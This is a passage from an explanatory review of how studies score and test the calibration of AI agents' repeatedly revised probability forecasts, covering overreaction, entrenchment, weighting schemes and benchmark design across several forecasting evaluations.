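where V is the variance of the true starting beliefs. If those beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise is 5 points, the score is about −0.06. The remedy is to use the belief one step *before* the starting belief to predict the revision, since its error doesn't appear in the revision. In the simulation with an ideal reasoner, this moved the average score from −0.035 to 0.002. He and colleagues made no such correction, but noise alone would have hidden entrenchment in their data rather than created it.

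After the corrections, the models still overreacted in every round. Excess movement was positive and the Martingale Score was negative, whether or not the prompt included the chemical names and descriptions. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. This first move was larger than the drop in uncertainty justified, although a large first move can be reasonable because the first data often carry the most information.

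The judge's readings had a correlation of 0.76 with beliefs that Akke and colleagues inferred from the models' chosen experiments, so the readings appear to carry real information about what the models believed. However, the corrections assume that the judge's errors in different rounds are independent, which would be false if the judge consistently misread a model's style of writing.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, had models state their probabilities directly, so no judge was needed. Each model read a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug increases the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell. It gave a probability with no evidence, then with one experimental result, and so on up to 16. The test set contained 768 hypotheses, half of them true, and the answer to each came from a held-out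 experiment.

Igoe and colleagues drew a reliability diagram for the updates instead of the probabilities. A move from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. If updates of that size are right, the odds of being true should be four times as high for hypotheses that receive them as for hypotheses that started from a similar probability and barely moved. The diagram plots the actual change in odds against the stated change, both on a logarithmic scale. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size, and a slope below 1 means overreaction.

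Every model had a slope below 1. The table shows what that implies for a model that moves from 50% to 80%, assuming its slope applies to an update of that size.

| Model | Slope | Probability the evidence justified |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, stating a probability directly | 0.89 | 77% |
| Ibis0, classifier version | 0.41 | 64% |
| Qwen3, stating a probability directly | 0.13 | 54% |

Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3, an open model, with proper scoring rules to produce Ibis0. The leading commercial models they tested, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell between the extremes of 0.13 and 0.89. The uncertainty interval included 1 only for the Ibis0 version at 0.89.

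Noise explains part of the overreaction. Igoe and colleagues used one answer for each amount of evidence, and they acknowledge that random variation between answers pulls the slope towards zero. The classifier is the clearest case of overreaction in the study because it always gives the same answer to the same input, so this variation can't explain its slope of 0.41.

The classifier also had the best Brier score of any model tested, at 0.177, so a model can forecast well overall and still move too far in response to single pieces of evidence. Igoe and colleagues found another kind of incoherence when they presented the same evidence in different orders. A coherent model would reach the same final probability each time. The classifier gave early evidence more extra weight than the other two Ibis0 versions did.

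These studies show no common tendency, but they examined different situations. The evidence for overreaction is the strongest, because it comes from two studies with different methods and remains after at least some control for noise. But both studies gave models experimental data. The evidence of caution comes from small models reading headlines, and the evidence of entrenchment comes from models reasoning alone. None of the studies followed an agent that searched for news and revised its own published forecasts over several weeks. Finding out whether such an agent tends to overreact or underreact requires checking its own record.

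### Coherent revisions about the wrong event

A path can pass these tests even if it has nothing to do with the question. Suppose an agent misreads the port-strike question, forecasts a strike at a different port, and revises by the right amount as news arrives from that port. Wilkinson and Ferro describe the general case, in which a calibrated path for one event is tested against the outcome of an unrelated event. Only the last number in their test depends on the outcome. With 30 quotes on a path, the mismatch would leave 29 of the 30 numbers unchanged, so the test would probably not reject the path.

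Including the outcome in the movement test helps catch miscalibration when the agent's final quotes are confident, but not when they are near 50%. A final quote of 95% on an event that has an even chance adds 0.45 to the expected movement but removes only 0.05 of uncertainty. But an agent that quotes 50% on every question passes the test even if only 10% of the events happen, because the step from 50% to either outcome always adds 0.25 of movement and removes 0.25 of uncertainty. A simple calibration check would catch this error.

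An agent that always gives the correct base rate on fixed-date questions passes these tests, just as it passes a calibration check. He et al. suggest that the Martingale Score could serve as a training objective, but an agent trained on it alone would have no reason to learn anything about the question.

An analyst can make the tests more demanding by trying to predict revisions from other information the agent had. Wilkinson and Ferro propose a version in which each forecast must account for a specified set of data as well as the earlier forecasts. For example, the analyst could record a prediction market's price each morning and the agent's revision that afternoon. If the agent could see the price before its previous quote, the price should not predict the revision. If the agent's quote tends to rise after the market has risen, the agent is reacting too slowly to news it could have used,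 even if its past quotes show no unusual pattern.

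## How studies of AI forecasters have scored repeated forecasts

Researchers who study AI forecasters mean different things by repeated forecasts. Some ask a model the same question on several dates, and it starts from scratch each time. EvolveCast does this, collecting one forecast before a news item and one after. Others record how an agent's probability changes during a single research session. Only a few let an agent maintain its forecasts for weeks as news arrives, as in the port-strike example.

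### Asking the same question afresh

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built an early forecasting system from GPT-4 models and a news search. They tested it on 914 yes/no questions from five forecasting sites. For each question they simulated forecasts on up to five dates, each time giving the system only articles published by then. They averaged the Brier scores over each question's dates, then over all questions. The system scored 0.179 and the human crowd scored 0.149.

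The five dates bunch together near the start of a question. Date number k falls

(scheduled length in days − 1)^(k/5)

days after the question opens. The average question was scheduled to run for about 70 days, which puts the forecasts on days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. Equal weights give a very different average from time-weighting:

| Day of forecast | Weight in the study | Weight if each forecast stood until the next |
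|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 20% | 11% |
| 13 | 20% | 25% |
| 30 | 20% | 58% |
| 69 | 20% | 1% |

When scoring people, some of the sites take into account how long each forecast stood. Halawi and colleagues' published results suggest that giving later dates more weight would widen the gap between system and crowd, although they told a reader who raised the issue that it should narrow the gap a bit. The gap was 0.030 overall and 0.024 on the first three dates, which supplied about two-thirds of the forecasts, so it must have been about 0.04 on the last two. With the weights in the last column, the overall gap would grow to roughly 0.035. The researchers also noticed that the crowd improved faster than their system as resolution approached. They suspected that the system's forecasts stayed too cautious after the evidence had become decisive.

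The researchers spread the forecast dates between each question's opening and its scheduled close, then dropped any date after the resolution, which left 86% of the dates. They had considered spreading the dates between the opening and the resolution, which would have given every question the same number of forecasts, but they rejected this because the dates would then have hinted at the answer.

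This fixes the dates in advance but not the weights. One question, which opened on 17 April 2023, asked whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off by the end of that month. The rocket flew on 20 April, after only two of the five dates, so each of those two got half of the question's weight. If it had not flown by the deadline, all five dates would have counted, each with a fifth of the weight. If the launch could have happened only on 20 April, a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance would have got the best expected score by reporting 71% on the first two dates. Score truncation, which here means always dividing by five, would remove this distortion. The crowd's forecasts got the same weights, so the comparison between system and crowd is probably more reliable than either score.

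The reported standard errors of 0.003 treat all forecasts as independent, and Halawi and colleagues warn that this probably makes them too small. Each question has about 4.3 forecast dates on average, so the standard errors would roughly double if forecasts on the same question were completely dependent. Even then, the overall gap would be much too large to attribute to chance.

The system's two narrow wins over the crowd on selected forecasts are weak evidence that it forecasts better. On forecasts where the crowd's probability was between 30% and 70%, the system won by 0.238 to 0.240, a lead of less than one standard error. It won by 0.240 to 0.247 when the researchers also kept only the first three dates and only forecasts for which the search had found at least five relevant articles. That lead was little more than 1.5 standard errors, and the standard errors were already too small. The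 selection was fair, because the system could check all of these conditions before forecasting.

*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) uses a "weighted Brier score" whose weights depend on the outcome. To balance an uneven dataset, it averages the scores for events that happened and events that didn't separately, then gives the two averages equal weight. But if 20% of the events happen, each of those counts four times as much as one that doesn't, so a forecaster who believes 20% would get the best expected score by reporting 50%.

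### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena, the benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, asks language models to forecast live events on Kalshi at several times before they close. Each time, all the models receive the same news sources and current market prices. Each forecast comes halfway between the previous one and the close, so the forecasts bunch together near the end. For example, the models could forecast an event 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days before it closes. If all five forecasts counted equally, the last two would make up 40% of the score. Time-weighting would give them 12.5% and the first forecast 50%.

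The choice matters because some models beat the market at long lead times but fell behind it near resolution. The researchers therefore plot the market's score alongside the models' scores at each lead time. They also exclude forecasts made within three hours of resolution, reasoning that these mostly test who has the latest news. That is reasonable for sports, which made up 76% of the events and usually end at a predictable time. For events that can end without warning, this cut-off can only be applied in hindsight, so one based on the scheduled close would be safer.

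Over 1,367 Kalshi events, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. GPT-5 had a clearer lead on expected calibration error, at 0.042 against 0.069. However, the two measures weight events differently. An event can contain many yes/no markets, such as one for each team that might win a championship. The Brier score is averaged over events, so each event counts once. The calibration error pools forecasts on individual markets, so a championship with 30 teams counts 30 times as much as an event with one market.

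The dataset has about 53 markets per event. At most one team can win a championship, so nearly all of the forecasts for it should be low, and many easy low forecasts can make errors on other markets count for less. Giving each event equal weight in the calibration curve would show whether GPT-5's lead holds for a typical event. The lead also partly reflects the market prices, which the models saw before forecasting. On average, models given only the prices did almost as well as those given prices and news.

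The researchers also found that models are more cautious than the market, but they based this on a plot of only the markets that resolved "yes". The models mostly gave lower probabilities than the market did, but so would a model that leaned towards "no" on every question. Adding markets that resolved "no" would distinguish caution from this bias, because a cautious model would give higher probabilities than the market on those questions.

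### Fixed rounds in ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that gives forecasters little choice about when to forecast. According to Chai and colleagues, the organisers collect forecasts every two weeks within a 24-hour window. Everyone forecasts at nearly the same time, so no entrant gains by updating more often.

Some of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and resolve when the event is settled. Others come from regularly published data. One of these asked whether the average temperature at the Orly weather station in France would be higher on 6 September 2026 than on 30 August. Data questions can ask for forecasts at up to eight horizons, from one week to ten years.

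Forecasts at several horizons each have their own outcome, so they are not revisions of one another. They help with unresolved questions, since an analyst can score a one-week forecast after a week while a ten-year forecast stays open. The early scores are fair because the date of each check is fixed beforehand.

Market questions don't have this protection. Chai and colleagues scored the 229 questions from a late-August round that had resolved by 16 September. This brings back the bias toward surprisingly early resolutions for any market questions among them that could end early. The bias affects judgments of the agents' calibration more than comparisons between agents on the same questions. They also excluded three agents that finished after the submission deadline, since those agents could have searched for the answers.

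The weighting of the two question types also affects the average score. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested an agent called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster on past questions from two rounds, two weeks apart. The 200 market questions had one outcome each, while the 200 data questions had a total of 591. Converted to Brier scores, the agent scored about 0.026 on market questions and 0.139 on data questions. The average would be 0.083 if the two types were weighted equally, as in ForecastBench, and 0.111 if every outcome were weighted equally.

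Murphy treated each outcome as independent when estimating the uncertainty of comparisons between the agent and its rivals, although each data question supplied about three outcomes. The agent's significant lead over two rivals on data questions is therefore less certain than it looks. Murphy did, however, resample whole questions in a separate test of the agent's design.

Only 355 of the 400 questions were distinct, so about 45 appeared in both rounds. Each of these has two forecasts made on dates fixed in advance, which is enough for a simple test of whether the first forecast predicts the revision. With about 45 pairs, the test would detect only large errors.

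Scores from different rounds are hard to compare. GPT-4.5 was the best model in Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's update on the benchmark, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, with a Brier score of 0.101. The much newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.184 in the sample used by Chai and colleagues. The difference probably comes more from the questions and the scoring than from the models.

### Revisions within a research session

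Lead time hardly changes within a single research session, so any improvement in the forecasts comes from the agent's research rather than from the event getting closer.

Chai and colleagues trained a model to stop about four times per session and write down its current probabilities, its evidence and what it still needed to find out. The software then deleted the raw search results, and the model continued from its notes. They trained two versions, one with PPO and one with GRPO, which are both reinforcement-learning methods. They rewarded both versions for the quality of their research, as judged by another model, regardless of how the questions resolved.

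The table shows the average Brier scores on the 229 ForecastBench questions and on 126 questions from Polymarket. Lower is better.

| Version and questions | First recorded probability | Last recorded probability | Submitted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ForecastBench | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| GRPO, ForecastBench | 0.176 | 0.183 | 0.176 |
| PPO, Polymarket | 0.177 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| GRPO, Polymarket | 0.187 | 0.153 | 0.160 |

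Only the submitted forecast counts towards the benchmark results. It can differ from the last recorded probability because the model may do more research after writing its final set of notes.

On ForecastBench, research clearly helped the PPO version. The GRPO version became more confident, with the average probability on its favoured side rising from 69.8% to 74.9%, but its Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183. A change that small could be chance, so the safest conclusion is that the research made no difference to its accuracy.

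The ranking of GRPO and PPO depends on which forecast is scored. GRPO was ahead on the first recorded probability, but PPO gained the lead through research and was ahead on the submitted forecast. Scoring only the submitted forecast would not show this change.

One Polymarket question asked whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 during a certain week. The PPO version started at 98% because it had found a reported high of $189.33. It then accounted for the rule that only prices after the market's creation counted, and lowered its forecast to 58%, 47% and finally 45%. The event did not happen, so the final forecast has a Brier score of 0.20, while the average score of all four forecasts is 0.43.

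Scoring only the final quote makes sense for a session like this. Nobody outside the session relied on the 98%, and pooling would penalise the agent for recording a view it later corrected. Time-weighting would have the same drawback, and a slow web page could also change the score. The earlier quotes are more useful for finding where the agent goes wrong.

Chai and colleagues averaged the paths after lining up the sessions by the share completed. Which quote counts as the halfway one therefore depends on how long the session went on afterwards. Lining up the quotes by their order (first, second and so on) would avoid using information from later in the session.

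Chai and colleagues' calibration results use one submitted forecast per question. On the Polymarket questions, which were due to resolve the next day, the PPO version gave 26 forecasts with at least 90% confidence, and all 26 were right. That is a good record, but a forecaster that was right only 90% of the time at this level would still have a 6% chance of getting all 26 right. The model they started from was clearly overconfident. It gave 42% of its forecasts with more than 80% confidence, and only 77% of those were right. The researchers left out events whose market price had already settled near certainty by the submission deadline. This rule is fair because it uses only what was known at the deadline, and it keeps easy questions from diluting the errors.

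Murphy's agent records a probability at each of up to ten steps. It researches each question in several separate sessions, usually five, and Murphy scores only the combined final forecast. One question asked whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, which it did not. In one of the five sessions, the agent's probability fell from 50% to 5% after the first search, then rose to 65% when the agent found the US president's order to rename the gulf. It stayed there for several steps, then dropped to 28% when the agent submitted its forecast.

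| What is scored | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Final forecast of this session (28%) | 0.08 |
| Average over all 11 recorded probabilities | 0.34 |
| Average forecast of the five sessions (57%) | 0.32 |

The path's movement, including the last step to the outcome, is 0.78, about three times the initial uncertainty of 0.25. One path isn't enough to establish overreaction, but the final drop of 37 points is suspicious by itself. According to Murphy, no new search result prompted it. The agent had already seen signs that the site used old, static maps, but took them fully into account only when it committed to an answer. A coherent forecaster would have lowered its probability as soon as it saw those signs.

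Murphy's repeated sessions also give an estimate of sampling noise. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model, forecasts of the same market question varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points. This fell to 3.0 points when the agent kept a running summary of its beliefs, but with GPT-5.4 the variation rose slightly when the agent kept one. If an agent researched a question afresh every day, independent noise of 9.4 points would add about 0.018 to the expected movement of each revision, and noise of 3.0 points would add about 0.002.

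### Forecasts maintained for weeks

FutureSim comes closest to testing an agent that maintains its forecasts, although it replays past news instead of running live. Goel and colleagues report both the time-weighted total described earlier and results based on the latest forecast for each question, however old it is.

GPT-5.5 also answered each question afresh, one day before it resolved. Its top answer was right 31.2% of the time, compared with 24.8% for the forecasts it had maintained through the simulation. In both cases it could search the news up to that day. The maintained forecasts may have been out of date, or the agent may have stuck to its earlier views. The fresh version could also concentrate on one question at a time. Sorting the maintained forecasts by time since their last revision would help separate these explanations. If recently revised forecasts were as accurate as fresh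 ones, the main problem would be that the agent left other forecasts too long without updating them.

Another experiment suggests that agents stick to their earlier views. Goel and colleagues started five agents with the initial forecasts of the weakest one. By the end, none had returned to zero, the score for making no forecasts, even though the agents could see that their scores were negative. The researchers also saw agents treat their own earlier notes as established fact and then make overconfident mistakes. But the notes helped overall, since the agents did worse without their memory.

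Goel and colleagues call GPT-5.5 significantly overconfident because 27.4% of its wrong final answers had a probability of at least 50%, and 9.1% had at least 75%. Those percentages don't prove it, since even a calibrated forecaster is sometimes confident and wrong. The missing piece is how many confident answers were right, and the overall accuracy puts a limit on that:

1. GPT-5.5 was right on about 82 of the 330 questions and wrong on about 248.
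2. About 23 wrong answers had a probability of 75% or more. For these to fit with calibration, at least three times as many answers in that range should be right, or about 68.
3. About 45 wrong answers had a probability between 50% and 75%. At least as many in that range should be right.
4. Calibration would therefore require about 113 right answers, and there were only 82 in total.

Luck could explain the shortfall only under the generous assumptions that almost all the right answers were above 50% and most of the confident forecasts were near the bottom of their range. The final forecasts were therefore probably overconfident. This result doesn't cover the forecasts that stood earlier in the simulation. Assessing their calibration would require a time-weighted calibration curve.

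AI systems also enter live forecasting tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026* compiles Metaculus's own analyses, including four quarterly contests between bots and professional forecasters, and finds the professionals ahead. The evidence such a contest provides about revision depends on which forecast counts, because a time-weighted score favours bots that update hourly, whereas a spot score mostly does not.

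Among the successful bots in one survey, capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum had the strongest correlation of any practice with better results (0.48). Caps limit the log score's penalties for confident mistakes, so they should matter most when late forecasts count heavily.

Very little direct evidence shows whether continuously revised AI forecasts are calibrated. Some studies ask the model afresh each time, so it has no earlier forecast to neglect or defend. Others run the agent for a single session, during which the world barely changes. FutureSim avoids both limitations, but it covers one three-month period and its agents never faced a live question. None of these studies follows a live agent for weeks and checks whether its standing forecasts are calibrated.

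Goel and colleagues point out that live evaluations take a long time to give reliable results and are hard to repeat because conditions keep changing. Measuring calibration also takes many questions. To measure how often 70% forecasts come true to within five percentage points, a study needs about 320 unrelated questions with forecasts near 70%, whereas FutureSim had 330 questions in total.

Simulated worlds could ease the shortage of outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks models to forecast events in the strategy game Freeciv, and lists forecasts revised over several snapshots of a game as a direction for future work. It also proposes replaying the same starting position many times with different random numbers, then scoring a forecast against how often the event happens. If the organisers did this from every snapshot, they could score each forecast in a series against its own frequency.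 Suppose an agent forecasts 90% halfway through a game, and the event happens in 62 of 100 replays from that point. A single question would then be enough to show that the forecast was clearly too high. An agent that is calibrated in Freeciv could still misjudge real news, so this method would complement live tests, not replace them.
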